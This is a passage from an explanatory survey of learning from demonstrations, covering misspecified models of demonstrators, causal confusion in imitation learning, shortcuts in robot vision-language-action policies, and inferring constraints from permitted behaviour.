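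We can check the bound on the example of the impatient woman, with $\beta = 1$ and the later prize known to be worth between 0 and 4, which makes the curvature $c$ about 0.012. If the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9, the actual error is 2.07, but the bound allows an error of 7.4, which is useless because it is larger than the whole range. If the learner assumes 0.51, the actual error is 0.12 and the bound allows 0.14, so the theorem is informative when the model is already good.

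Log-concavity means roughly that once an action has become less attractive as $\theta$ rises, it cannot become more attractive again. Hong and colleagues found a simple exception to this natural-sounding condition. In a grid of nine squares, going up from the centre is the best move when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

They then tested whether reward errors stay in proportion to model errors for more realistic biases. In three small grids, a simulated person could go past lava to a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer square worth 1. Some of the simulated people underestimated how often they would slip, and others were short-sighted. In Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, the learner had to infer the pad's position from players who misjudged the effect of the engines or were still learning the game. In every case, the reward error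 grew at most in proportion to the model error.

To test real behaviour, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate all of them together. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed near-optimal play misjudged where they were trying to land. As the researchers gradually mixed the imitated human policy into the learner's model, the error fell steadily. This is encouraging, but the test was easy because only one number was unknown and each step moved the model straight towards the policy that had produced the data, which a researcher improving a model of human behaviour wouldn't know.

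Skalse and Abate object to the theorem's assumptions, because most IRL problems have no unique best-fitting reward and Hong and colleagues did not establish when log-concavity holds. Skalse and Abate also object to the distance measure, because two sets of reward numbers can be almost equal and still rank all policies in opposite orders, as when one uses 0.01 and the other uses $-0.01$. Hong and colleagues acknowledge the first two limits and suggest better distance measures for future work. The disagreement is mostly about which rewards the learner has to consider. If the reward has a few well-chosen parameters, a better model of the demonstrator can be expected to improve the inferred reward, but if every transition has its own free parameter, improvement is not certain.

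### What predictable mistakes reveal

Besides removing an error, the right model of the demonstrator can let a learner get information from mistakes. In the example of the three routes to the building, a noisy demonstrator's mistakes showed how the options compare, but mistakes reveal some values much better than others. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between options worth 10, 5 and $-100$. An optimal demonstrator always takes the 10, so its choices don't show which of the other two is better. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with $\beta = 0.5$ takes the 5 about 8% of the time and practically never takes the $-100$, so a learner that knows $\beta$ can infer the order of all three and the gap of 5 between the top two.

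The learner finds out much less about how bad the third option is, because demonstrators reveal how bad a mistake is by making it, and they hardly ever make the worst ones. If the demonstrator never picks this $-100$ option in 1,000 choices, the learner can be fairly sure that it is worth less than about $-1.5$. After a million such choices, that bound falls only to about $-15$.

*Human irrationality* tests how far this extends to biases other than noise. Chan and colleagues simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, an illusion of control over chance events, and loss aversion, a tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. They used 20 random environments, each with 64 possible rewards, and the learner knew the exact bias. For every kind except loss aversion, at least one strength of the bias let the learner infer the reward better than it could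 from a perfectly rational person.

A driving simulation shows why a short-sighted demonstrator can reveal more about their reward than a far-sighted one. A driver merging into traffic has one of four possible rewards, which differ in how much the driver cares about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way with any of them, so the recordings provide almost none of the information needed to tell the four apart. A driver who plans only three steps ahead leaves the road to overtake if the preference for speed is strong enough and merges normally otherwise, which provides about half of that information. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, although a learner that mistook this for ordinary behaviour would again have the wrong model of the demonstrator.

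The gain disappears if the learner doesn't know about the bias. When Chan and colleagues' learner assumed that biased people were Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions were sometimes worse than its guess before seeing the demonstrations. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger one. The learner infers that the distant reward can't be much larger.

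An approximately right model was often enough to avoid this. In many cases a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did a learner that assumed a low discount factor when the person planned a fixed number of steps ahead, or the reverse. The people in these experiments were all simulated because, as Chan and colleagues point out, nobody has independent access to a real person's reward function to check the inferred one against.

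### Options the demonstrator did not have

A learner that correctly models how a person chooses can still be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, brightly coloured packet of peanuts. The shop also has a cheaper packet with more peanuts, but its packaging is dull and the shopper never notices it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

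The Boltzmann formula compares the chosen option with all the options the learner thinks were available, so an error in that list changes what the learner infers from every choice. If the person picks something that isn't on the list, the learner discovers that its model is wrong, and Freedman and colleagues suggest that it should then fall back on a safe behaviour. The problem is harder when the chosen option is on the list, because the choice then doesn't reveal the error.

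The experiments tested each of these types of error in four grids with lava and a goal, using random lists of routes for the simulated person and the robot. They compared the robot's performance with that of a robot that knew the person's real options. When both lists included the best route, the robot tended to become overconfident if its list was too short and underconfident if it was too long. For every type, the typical error did no damage because the robot ended up with an equally good route. The worst results came when the person's list lacked the best route and each list also contained routes that the other lacked. Some losses were then about ten times the largest loss in the two most similar types of error. In the most extreme case, the person's choice looks to the robot like the worst possible way to pursue the person's actual goal, so the robot infers the opposite goal.

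Some errors cancel on average. Suppose the person would choose the same route from list X as from list Y. If the robot assumes X when the truth is Y, it may do worse than a robot that knows the truth. But if it assumes Y when the truth is X, it does better than the informed robot by the same amount. If both situations are equally likely, the expected loss is zero. This average may not hold for a particular robot, because its designer may make the same kind of error every time.

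Freedman and colleagues show how such an error might arise. In another grid, a simulated person takes "goal" to mean the place where the task must end, and so considers only routes that finish there, all of which are long and cross some lava. The robot treats the goal as one source of reward among several, so it wrongly assumes the person also considered and rejected a route that avoids the lava. This misunderstanding about one route leads it to infer a badly wrong reward.

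### Surpassing a poor demonstrator

Sometimes a designer knows that the demonstrations are poor and wants the agent to outperform them. Suppose a demonstrator tries three times to fill a 300-millilitre cup with tea, pouring 100, 150 and then 200 millilitres. A learner that assumes the demonstrator is roughly optimal will conclude that the ideal amount is about 150 millilitres. If someone also tells the learner that each attempt was better than the one before, it has evidence that more tea is better, and it can pour more than the demonstrator did.

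The method known as T-REX works in this way. It trains a reward function on pairs of ranked demonstrations, so that the better one receives the higher total. The usual formula for the probability that a person ranks demonstration $\tau_1$ above $\tau_2$ is

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{\exp R(\tau_1)}{\exp R(\tau_1) + \exp R(\tau_2)},$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the total reward along the demonstration. The ranking supplies a judgement that is missing from the actions themselves, namely which behaviour was closer to what somebody wanted. The learner no longer has to assume that any of the demonstrations was good.

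D-REX produces the ranking automatically. It first clones the demonstrator's policy, then runs the clone with increasing amounts of random action. It assumes that the noisier versions are worse and trains a reward on that ranking. This works if the demonstrator is better than random. If a person takes the worse of two actions 90% of the time, adding random actions improves the behaviour, so the ranking is reversed.

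An agent trained on such a reward surpasses its teacher if the regret caused by errors in the inferred reward is smaller than the teacher's regret. A poor teacher is easier to surpass, but the agent also has to extrapolate further. In the tea example, a reward proportional to the amount poured makes the robot fill the cup to the brim, which may be better than any of the demonstrations, and then keep pouring. None of the three attempts included an overflow, so the ranking contained no information about when pouring more makes the result worse.

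Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, point out that the theory behind ranked demonstrations guarantees an improvement on the demonstrator but not the recovery of the rewards that make the best behaviour optimal. Rankings are also unavailable when demonstrators are equally good at different tasks. Their own method needs, for each demonstrator $k$, an upper limit $\varepsilon_k$ on how much value that person loses compared with the best policy. It keeps every reward $r$ that respects all of these limits:

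$$\max_{d}\; r^\top d \;-\; r^\top d_k \;\le\; \varepsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k.$$

Here $d_k$ gives the share of discounted time that demonstrator $k$ spends on each state-action pair, and the maximum is over all shares that some policy could produce. The rewards are non-negative and sum to 1, which fixes their scale.

Suppose ten people carry tea by one of three routes, and the true reward is 1 for the hallway and 0 for the rug or the garden. Nine of them take the hallway on 40% of their trips and the rug on 60%. The tenth takes the hallway on 40% and the garden on 60%. Each person loses an average of 0.6 per trip, and the learner is given 0.6 as the most anyone loses. A learner that fits one Boltzmann-rational model to all the trips infers that the rug is best, because the rug accounts for 54% of them. Kim and colleagues' method instead excludes any reward under which someone would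 lose more than 0.6. It excludes the reward that values only the rug, because the tenth person would lose 1, and the reward that values only the garden, because the other nine would each lose 1. Of the three rewards that value a single route, only the true one remains, even though everyone took the hallway on fewer than half of their trips.

Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of surviving rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that if the limits are small and some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to the optimal behaviour, every surviving reward rates that behaviour as nearly best. They also prove a similar result in which no demonstrator has to be nearly optimal, provided the demonstrators are varied enough that every seriously wrong reward violates at least one demonstrator's limit. They construct cases in which a ranking method and a maximum entropy method both keep a fixed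 error, while the guaranteed error of their own method can be made arbitrarily small.

The surviving set still includes the constant reward, so the learner again needs a rule for choosing a reward from the set. All the guarantees also assume that the limits are correct. If the nine people in the example lose 0.6 but the learner believes that they lose at most 0.5, it excludes the true reward, and no further demonstrations can restore it.

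## Copying actions without knowing their causes

An agent that only copies actions needs no model of the demonstrator's goals or mistakes, so errors in such a model can't mislead it. But it can still respond to the wrong parts of a state, because the recordings don't show which part prompted each action.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two neural networks that learn to drive by behavioural cloning from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions accurately, but only the second can drive, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

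*Causal confusion* occurs when a learner relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's actions but does not cause them. An odd symptom is that the policy gets worse when it receives more information.

### Why recordings don't expose the mistake

De Haan and colleagues explain the problem with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Some parts of the current state, such as a pedestrian on the road, have an arrow to the driver's action, while others, such as the brake light, have none. But the previous state and the previous action have arrows to every part of the current state. A moment ago, the pedestrian made the driver brake, and braking switched on the light. The pedestrian is still there, so the driver is still braking, and the light and the braking occur together even though the light does not cause the braking.

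Engineers usually test a cloned policy on demonstrations held out from training. This test can't detect the mistake, because the light accompanies braking in those recordings too. On the road, however, the network's own actions control the light. When a pedestrian steps out, the light is off, so the network doesn't brake and the light stays off.

Cloning estimates $p(A \mid X)$, the probability of each action $A$ when the learner observes $X$. To drive, the network needs $p(A \mid do(X))$, the probability of each action if somebody had set $X$ by hand. Turning the light on or off with a switch would not change how the driver brakes, so $p(A \mid do(X))$ doesn't depend on the light, although $p(A \mid X)$ does. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a learner can get $p(A \mid do(X))$ right only if it has the right causal graph.

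Causal confusion differs from *compounding error*, in which a small mistake takes a cloned policy to a state that no demonstration covered, where it makes more mistakes. Suppose a policy errs with probability 0.001 at each of 100 steps and never recovers. On average it spends about 5 of the 100 steps off course, compared with 0.1 if it could recover at once. This can happen even if the policy relies on the right information, because the demonstrations never showed how to steer away from a kerb. The confused network fails in an ordinary situation, with a pedestrian in plain view. The two problems interact, since an agent that acts differently from the demonstrator changes which things occur together, and de Haan and colleagues argue that causal confusion often causes failures that look like compounding error.

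A different problem arises when the demonstrator responds to something that, unlike the pedestrian, is missing from the learner's input. For example, a driver may respond to a siren while the camera records only images.

### Repeating the last action

The most common case of causal confusion involves the demonstrator's previous action. Suppose a driving recording has 1,000 frames and the driver switches between the brake and the accelerator in 10 of them. A policy that repeats the previous action is right in 990 frames, or 99%. A policy that responds to the traffic lights but misreads them in 3% of frames scores 97%. Training and tests on held-out recordings both favour the first policy. But that policy will never start a car that is stopped with the brake on, whatever colour the light is.

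A learner can repeat the previous action only if it can tell what that action was. A single camera image doesn't show how fast the surrounding cars are moving, so engineers often give the policy several recent images. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, point out that two successive images also reveal what the driver just did. They expect copying to be a problem when actions are strongly correlated over time and the learner can easily recover past actions from its observations. Several earlier groups had found that policies drove best with only one image, even though policies with more images predicted held-out demonstrations better. Ordinary overfitting can't explain this, because it would have made the held-out predictions worse.

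In the 2019 experiments that introduced the idea, de Haan and colleagues created the problem deliberately. They used MountainCar, in which a car has to get up a hill, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained two networks on the same demonstrations, identical except that one also received the previous action, either as an extra number in the state or as a symbol on the game screen. Both networks predicted held-out actions almost perfectly. As the number of demonstrations grew, the network without the previous action approached the demonstrator's score, while the other needed many more demonstrations to do as well or never did. In Pong, the network that received the previous action predicted held-out actions better than the other but played worse.

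For evidence from a less artificial setting, they reproduced results by Wang and colleagues, who trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One policy received an overhead image and the car's recent path, and the other received only the image.

| Policy | Perplexity on held-out data (lower is better) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
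| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied a lot, with a spread of 5.72 around the first figure and 2.55 around the second, but the policy that predicted worse did better on all three measures of driving. Wang and colleagues had not set out to test for causal confusion, so de Haan and colleagues inferred it from these results.

Wen and colleagues looked for the cause more directly. They cloned policies for six simulated robots, giving each clone two successive observations but not the previous action. They then trained another network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the demonstrator's. The clone's prediction error was about a third of the demonstrator's for HalfCheetah, a running robot, and about a fortieth for a humanoid. The more predictable a clone was relative to its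 demonstrator, the less reward it tended to earn. A two-legged walker fell because its right knee stayed straight when it should have bent, and some HalfCheetahs never started to move.

### What the remedies add

Passive observation can't, in general, separate causes from things that merely accompany them, so each remedy adds information that the recordings lack.

De Haan and colleagues' method tries out the possible explanations. If the state has $n$ features, $2^n$ sets of features might be the causes of the action. With only a pedestrian and a brake light, there are four. The method trains a single network to handle every set. For each training example, it picks a set at random, replaces all other features with zero and also inputs which features remain. The trained network contains a policy for every set. Driving once with each policy can show whether "pedestrian only" or "light only"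 is right, which the demonstrations can't show.

The agent then runs some of these policies and records the total reward from each run. A linear regression estimates how much each feature contributes to the total, and the agent uses this estimate to choose which sets of features to try next. It could not try them all, since 30 features allow more than a billion sets. In MountainCar and Hopper, the method found the true causes within tens of runs. In Pong and UpNDown, it matched a policy that had never seen the previous action. The method requires somebody to score each run, which learning from demonstration was supposed to make unnecessary, but the score can be a single total.

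The method also needs features that separate the causes from everything else. When the researchers used a random rotation to mix MountainCar's features, the final score fell from $-137$ to $-145$. For the Atari games, they first had to train a network to compress each image into 30 or 50 separate features.

Another way to get new information is to ask the demonstrator. The most widely used method of this kind is DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011:

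1. Clone a policy from the demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator what they would do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat.

When the confused network rolls towards a pedestrian with the brake light off, the demonstrator says to brake. After enough of these corrections, the light no longer predicts braking. The same procedure also corrects compounding error, because it supplies examples from the situations the learner reaches by making mistakes.

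DAgger requires the demonstrator to label every kind of state the learner visits, which can take a lot of the demonstrator's time. A variant of de Haan and colleagues' method requires labels only for the states where its candidate policies disagree most. In MountainCar and Hopper, it improved on the confused policies with few labels, whereas DAgger needed hundreds in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to reach similar rewards. The labels did not help in the Atari games, and the researchers suggest this may be because agreement with an expert's actions is an imperfect guide to the final score. For some tasks, nobody can safely put the demonstrator in the learner's position; for example, a human driver can't wait until the car is about to hit someone and then show what to do.

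A demonstrator can sometimes create informative situations in advance by varying the starting state. If some recordings begin with the car stationary at a green light, the first action in each is to accelerate, so repeating the previous action is wrong. The variation has to break the particular link the learner might exploit. Wang and colleagues perturbed the expert's driving to collect more varied recordings, but their policy with history still drove worse than the one without it.

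The existing recordings may be enough if the engineer already knows what the learner is likely to mistake for a cause. Wen and colleagues split the policy into an encoder, which summarises the recent observations, and a decoder, which picks an action from the summary. A third network, the adversary, learns to predict the previous action from the summary, and the encoder learns to prevent this.

The encoder should keep some information about the previous action, because a driver who braked a moment ago usually should still be braking. Wen and colleagues therefore also give the adversary the correct current action, so the encoder has to remove only what the previous action would add to it. They report clear improvements in their simulated tasks without any further runs or questions. Their method supplements the recordings with the engineer's judgement that the previous action is the problem,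 so it would not help with a brake light that the engineer had not thought of.

Where people look also shows what they are attending to. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded 1,160 minutes of eye movements from people playing 15 Atari games. They turned these into a map of the important areas of each image, and trained the policy both to predict the player's action and to concentrate its internal activity in those areas. Compared with plain cloning, scores were on average 13.0% higher in the normal games and 27.1% higher in games that displayed the previous action on the screen. The gains varied widely between games. With the previous action displayed, Frostbite scores rose from 991 to 1,602, while UpNDown and RoadRunner scores hardly changed. In a driving simulator, the gain was 8.2% on routes from the training data and 8.5% on new ones.

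Eye movements help exclude a number in the corner that the player never looks at. But they can't exclude evidence of the previous action in how the ball or the car has moved, because the player is looking at the ball or the car. Banayeeanzade and colleagues accordingly say that they did not design their method for repeated actions. They also acknowledge that people sometimes look at things that don't affect their decisions.

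In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), the demonstrator tells the robot what matters by attaching position markers to the relevant objects and describing the task aloud. The robot blanks out everything else in each image and trains a policy on what is left. It then trains another network to extract the same features from complete images, so that it needs neither markers nor speech when it works alone.

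In one simulated task, a robot had to pick up a red block. The demonstrations placed the block only on the left or right of a table, and the tests also placed it in the middle. After 120 demonstrations, the robot trained with Dai and colleagues' method almost always succeeded in the middle, while each of the five comparison methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. The gap was smaller at the familiar positions, where their method succeeded more than 80% of the time and the others more than 50%. Part of the advantage may come from extra data, because their method also used images of randomly arranged scenes with known block positions, and most of the comparison methods did not. Dai and colleagues also assume that the demonstrator can identify everything relevant. If a driver brakes partly because of something at the edge of their vision and never mentions it, the learner will blank it out.

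### When the learner cannot see the cause

Choosing the right features doesn't help if the learner can't observe the cause. Suppose a driver knows from each morning's forecast whether the roads are icy. On icy days, the driver takes each stretch of road slowly 90% of the time, and on dry days only 10%. Half the days are icy. The learner has no access to the forecast or the road conditions, but it has a record of the car's speed on earlier stretches.

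In the recordings, the driver's speed on one stretch is strong evidence of whether the road is icy. If the driver took the first stretch fast, the road is dry with probability 0.9, and the driver will take the next stretch fast with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. A learner that models the recordings perfectly will make these same predictions.

When the learner drives, it has no information about ice, so it is equally likely to take the first stretch fast or slowly. Suppose it goes fast. If it then treats its own choice as evidence, as it would the driver's, it concludes that the probability of a dry road is 0.9, and it raises this to 0.99 after a second fast stretch. The probability is still 0.5, because the learner's own choices contain no information about the ice.

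Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the Foundations*, call such errors self-delusions. They studied sequence models, which learn to predict the next item in a sequence and can act by carrying out their own predictions. They show that such a model should treat its own actions as interventions, and update its beliefs only on what happens afterwards. In the example, a skid is evidence of ice, but the decision to drive fast is not. The difference is whether the probability of the action, $P(a \mid \theta)$, enters the calculation of how likely each hidden condition $\theta$ is once the learner has taken action $a$ and seen the outcome $o$:

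$$\underbrace{P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)}_{\text{watching the driver}} \qquad \underbrace{P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)}_{\text{acting itself}}$$

The model can learn to use the second formula for its own actions from corrections like DAgger's, but not from recordings of the driver alone. If the model drives fast and the driver then says what to do on the next stretch, the answer is "slow" on most icy days and "fast" on most dry ones. Since the model drives fast equally often on both, it learns that its previous speed doesn't predict the driver's answer.

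This removes the delusion, but the learner still isn't a good driver, because it now chooses at random between driving fast and driving slowly on every stretch. A sensible person who hadn't seen the forecast would probably drive slowly until they were sure, but no demonstration shows this, because the demonstrator had always seen the forecast.

### Shortcuts in recent robot policies

In the early experiments, researchers trained small networks on one task at a time. Many recent robots use *vision-language-action models*, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers train these models on demonstrations from many laboratories, and this variety might leave few misleading patterns in the data.

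Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, examined Open X-Embodiment, the largest open collection of robot recordings, with more than a million. They found that each laboratory's recordings are very alike and overlap little with those of other laboratories. Three models trained on the collection had learned to choose actions by the appearance of the scene. When instructed to put a spoon on a towel, they tried to pick up a can of cola, a task from another laboratory's recordings.

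A small calculation shows how merging datasets creates such patterns. Suppose two equally large datasets have no objects and no camera angles in common, and that within each dataset, the object and the angle are independent. The angle then reveals which dataset a recording came from, which is one bit of information about the object. Xing and colleagues divide this by the average entropy of the two variables, which gives

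$$\bar I = \frac{4}{C + 4},$$

where $C$ adds up the entropy, in bits, of the objects and of the angles within each dataset. If each dataset has one object and one angle, $C$ is 0 and $\bar I$ is 1, so the angle reveals the object completely. With four equally common objects and four equally common angles in each dataset, $C$ is 8 and $\bar I$ falls to a third. But the one bit of shared information is still there, because the angle still identifies the dataset. Only overlap between the datasets can remove it.

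Their tests on a real robot arm support this. They took a pre-trained model called π0 and trained it further on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle. When they swapped the angles, the robot succeeded in 20% of trials and often performed the task originally filmed from that angle. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both angles, the robot stopped confusing the tasks and succeeded in 75% of trials, even though neither original task had been filmed from the other angle. Generating artificial images from the missing angles raised success from 20% to 55%.

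More variety can also reduce performance. In a simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera angles from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own angle. The success rate with unfamiliar combinations of task and angle fell to zero, since the angle now identified the task exactly.

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports similar failures in three newer models, π0.5, GR00T-N1.6 and Being-H0.5. In one task, the robot had to pick one of two objects. All the objects and positions had appeared in training, but the test combined them with instructions in new ways. GR00T-N1.6 chose correctly in every trial when the instruction named the top or bottom object, but in only 5% of trials when it named the red or blue one. Guessing would have given 50%, so the colour words were affecting the model's choice, but in the wrong way. In training,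 "red" had been paired with a downward movement, and the robot moved down even when the red object was at the top.

In another task, the robot learned to pack a burger followed by either fries or a drink. The researchers then asked for fries followed by a drink.

| Model | Burger, then fries | Burger, then drink | Fries, then drink (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 60% | 45% | 5% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 75% | 40% | 15% |
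| Being-H0.5 | 65% | 40% | 0% |

The models usually reached for the burger, which came first in every training sequence. A variation on this task resembles the brake light example. Every demonstration started with two burgers on the table, and the demonstrator packed one before moving on to the fries. When a trial started with only one burger, the models skipped it and went straight to the fries, though the paper gives no success rates for this variation. In the demonstrations, one remaining burger had always meant that the first step was finished. Demonstrations that started with different numbers of burgers would have shown that the count doesn't matter.

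The same paper found that familiar benchmarks can hide these failures. On the LIBERO benchmark, where the scenes hardly vary, a model with no pre-training succeeded in 97.4% of trials, about as often as pre-trained versions. The versions did differ when tested in a changed environment, where broader pre-training data helped modestly. Out of five tasks in a row, the model completed an average of 3.67 without pre-training, 3.86 after pre-training on robot demonstrations, and 4.09 when the pre-training also included images with text.

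In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether more demonstrations remove shortcuts. They trained π0.5 on 125 to 1,000 demonstrations of putting a named object into a named container. Besides overall success, they measured how often an object held near the wrist camera diverted the robot from its target, and how often the gripper lifted after closing on nothing. In successful demonstrations, the target always fills the wrist camera's view and a lift always follows a grasp, so training penalizes neither habit.

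The researchers compared ordinary training with a method that changes the training data. The method edits distracting objects into the wrist camera's images without changing the correct action, describes each movement in more detail, and adds pieces of random and failed attempts, labelled with what the robot actually did.

| Demonstrations | Success, ordinary | Diverted, ordinary | Empty lifts, ordinary | Success, changed data | Diverted, changed data | Empty lifts, changed data |
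|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 30% | 74% | 86% | 48% | 38% | 46% |
| 250 | 36% | 70% | 84% | 66% | 28% | 34% |
| 500 | 42% | 68% | 82% | 84% | 20% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 66% | 80% | 96% | 14% | 18% |

Training on eight times as many ordinary demonstrations made the robot noticeably more successful but hardly affected the two shortcuts. With the changed data, 125 demonstrations gave the same success rate as 1,000 ordinary ones. Each success rate comes from 50 arrangements of objects, so small differences could be due to chance, but the contrast between the two methods is large. However, labelling failed attempts cannot teach the robot to reopen its gripper after an empty grasp if no recording shows this happening.

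Liu and colleagues also propose a way to detect shortcuts without running the robot. They edit a recorded observation and compare the policy's actions before and after. Some edits, such as placing an object out of the way, should make no difference, while others, such as naming a different target, should change the action by a known amount. A policy scores well only if it passes both kinds of test, so it can't succeed by ignoring its camera. Across 36 trained policies, this score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how well they avoided shortcut failures on the real robot, compared with 0.31 for ordinary task success. Recordings can therefore reveal causal confusion if someone who knows which changes should matter edits them first.

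On this evidence, adding more data has done little to reduce the problem, but varying the data has helped when it separated the cause from whatever usually accompanied it. Xing and colleagues credit π0.5's developers with choosing its pre-training data carefully to avoid such correlations, yet the model still picked up shortcuts when later researchers trained it further on narrow sets of demonstrations. Those sets were small, so the results are weaker evidence about a model whose developers vary the demonstrations just as carefully in the final stage of training.

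### Whether inferring a reward avoids the problem

An agent that infers a reward and then plans would not wait for the brake light to come on before braking. Its model of the dynamics includes that braking causes the light, so it can predict that the light will stay off until it brakes. Running in the environment also helps. De Haan and colleagues also tested GAIL, a method related to IRL that compares the learner's own runs with the demonstrations. A car that never starts looks nothing like the demonstrations, so the comparison reveals the failure. In Hopper, GAIL overcame the confusion only after about 1,500 runs, and in the Atari games it never did better than chance.

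Knowing the dynamics doesn't tell the agent which outcomes the demonstrator cared about. Suppose the agent infers a reward from comparisons between pairs of recorded drives, as T-REX does, and people prefer the drives in which the car stops for more pedestrians. The brake light is also on for longer in those drives, so a reward for keeping the light on ranks every pair correctly, including pairs left out of training. The cloned policy braked when it saw the light, but an agent with this reward tries to keep the light on, and can get the most reward by driving with its brake lightly applied all day.

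*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2023) reports this pattern in several simulated tasks. The rewards learned from comparisons predicted held-out comparisons with very little error, yet agents that optimised those rewards behaved badly. Irrelevant features that accompanied the preferred behaviour made the problem worse, as did noise in the comparisons and gaps in what the learner could observe. Optimisation took the agents into situations unlike any in the recordings, where the learned reward was high and the true reward was low. An agent that copies actions without knowing their causes also leaves the recorded situations, but it does so by accident, not because optimisation steers it towards situations where a learned reward is too high.

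## Learning what is forbidden from examples of what is allowed

Any set of recordings leaves out far more actions than it contains. Suppose a robot records a woman cleaning a flat for a week. She never enters the study, because the owner has asked her not to. She never goes from the kitchen to the hall via the balcony, because it takes longer. She never lifts the piano, because she can't, and she never uses the fire extinguisher, because nothing catches fire. All four actions look the same in the recordings because none of them occurs.

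The difference matters when conditions change. If a ladder blocks the kitchen door, the robot should go by the balcony. If somebody wants the piano moved and the robot is stronger than the woman, it can lift the piano. In a fire, it should use the extinguisher. In every case, it should still stay out of the study. The owner's rule is a *constraint*, which excludes certain states or actions whatever reward they would bring. Researchers call the task of inferring such rules from behaviour *inverse constraint learning*.

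### When absence is evidence

E. Mark Gold showed in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967) that positive examples alone may not be enough to identify a language. His learner receives sentences of an unknown language one at a time, is never told which sentences are outside the language, and may revise its guess after each example. He proved that if the possible languages include every finite one and at least one infinite one, no learner is guaranteed to eventually settle on the right language.

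For example, suppose the cleaner works along an endless corridor and is allowed to enter either every room or only the rooms in some finite set. To learn the "every room" rule, the learner must at some point guess it after seeing her enter only finitely many rooms. If those are the only rooms she is allowed to enter, she will keep returning to them, and each visit will still fit the "every room" guess. To learn the narrower rule, the learner must therefore withdraw that guess when no new rooms appear. But if she then enters new rooms, it has to change its mind again, and some orders of visits can keep it switching forever.

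A learner can find out from the next permitted action that its rule is too strict, but never that it is too lenient. In a flat with finitely many rooms, it could avoid Gold's problem by treating everything it has not yet seen the woman do as forbidden. It would end up with the right rule if she eventually did everything she was allowed to do, including using the extinguisher.

Gold's result assumes that the examples can arrive in any order. If they are instead a random sample of what is allowed, an option's repeated absence is evidence that it is forbidden. Suppose the flat has ten rooms and the woman picks each room at random from those open to her. If a rule $h$ opens $|h|$ rooms, the probability of any particular series of $n$ permitted visits is $(1/|h|)^n$. If ten visits all fall within the same five rooms, they are $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times as likely under the rule "only these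 five" as under the rule "all ten". Psychologists call this the *size principle*: among the rules that allow all the examples, the one that allows least gains the most support.

But cleaners don't pick rooms at random. The woman may stay in five rooms because the other five are clean. To treat the absence of an action as evidence that it is forbidden, a learner needs an estimate of how often the action would have occurred if it were allowed.

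### Comparison with an unconstrained demonstrator

In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019), the learner is given the dynamics and the demonstrator's reward function. It infers the constraints that best explain why the demonstrations differ from what a demonstrator with that reward would otherwise do.

They assume a noisy demonstrator who takes each possible route with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. A ban removes every route that breaks it, and the remaining routes share out the lost probability. Suppose an unconstrained demonstrator would break the ban on a fraction $p$ of runs, and none of the $N$ recorded runs does so. Each recorded run is then $1/(1-p)$ times as likely with the ban as without it, so

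$$\frac{P(\text{recordings} \mid \text{ban})}{P(\text{recordings} \mid \text{no ban})} = \left(\frac{1}{1-p}\right)^{N}.$$

If an unconstrained agent would cross a certain tile in 30% of runs, ten runs that all avoid it are about 35 times as likely if crossing is banned as if it is allowed. If the agent would cross it in only 0.1% of runs, that ratio falls to about 1.01, and even 1,000 runs would raise it only to 2.7. Demonstrations therefore give almost no evidence of bans on acts the demonstrator had no reason to commit. A cleaner has no reason to pour bleach into the fish tank, so years of recordings would hardly distinguish a household that forbids it from one that doesn't mind.

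The calculation also depends on the learner having the right reward. Suppose a tile is allowed, but the woman dislikes it because it is cold and steps on it in only 0.1% of runs. A learner that doesn't know about the cold, and expects her to cross the tile in 30% of runs, will favour a ban by 35 to 1 after ten runs in which she avoids it.

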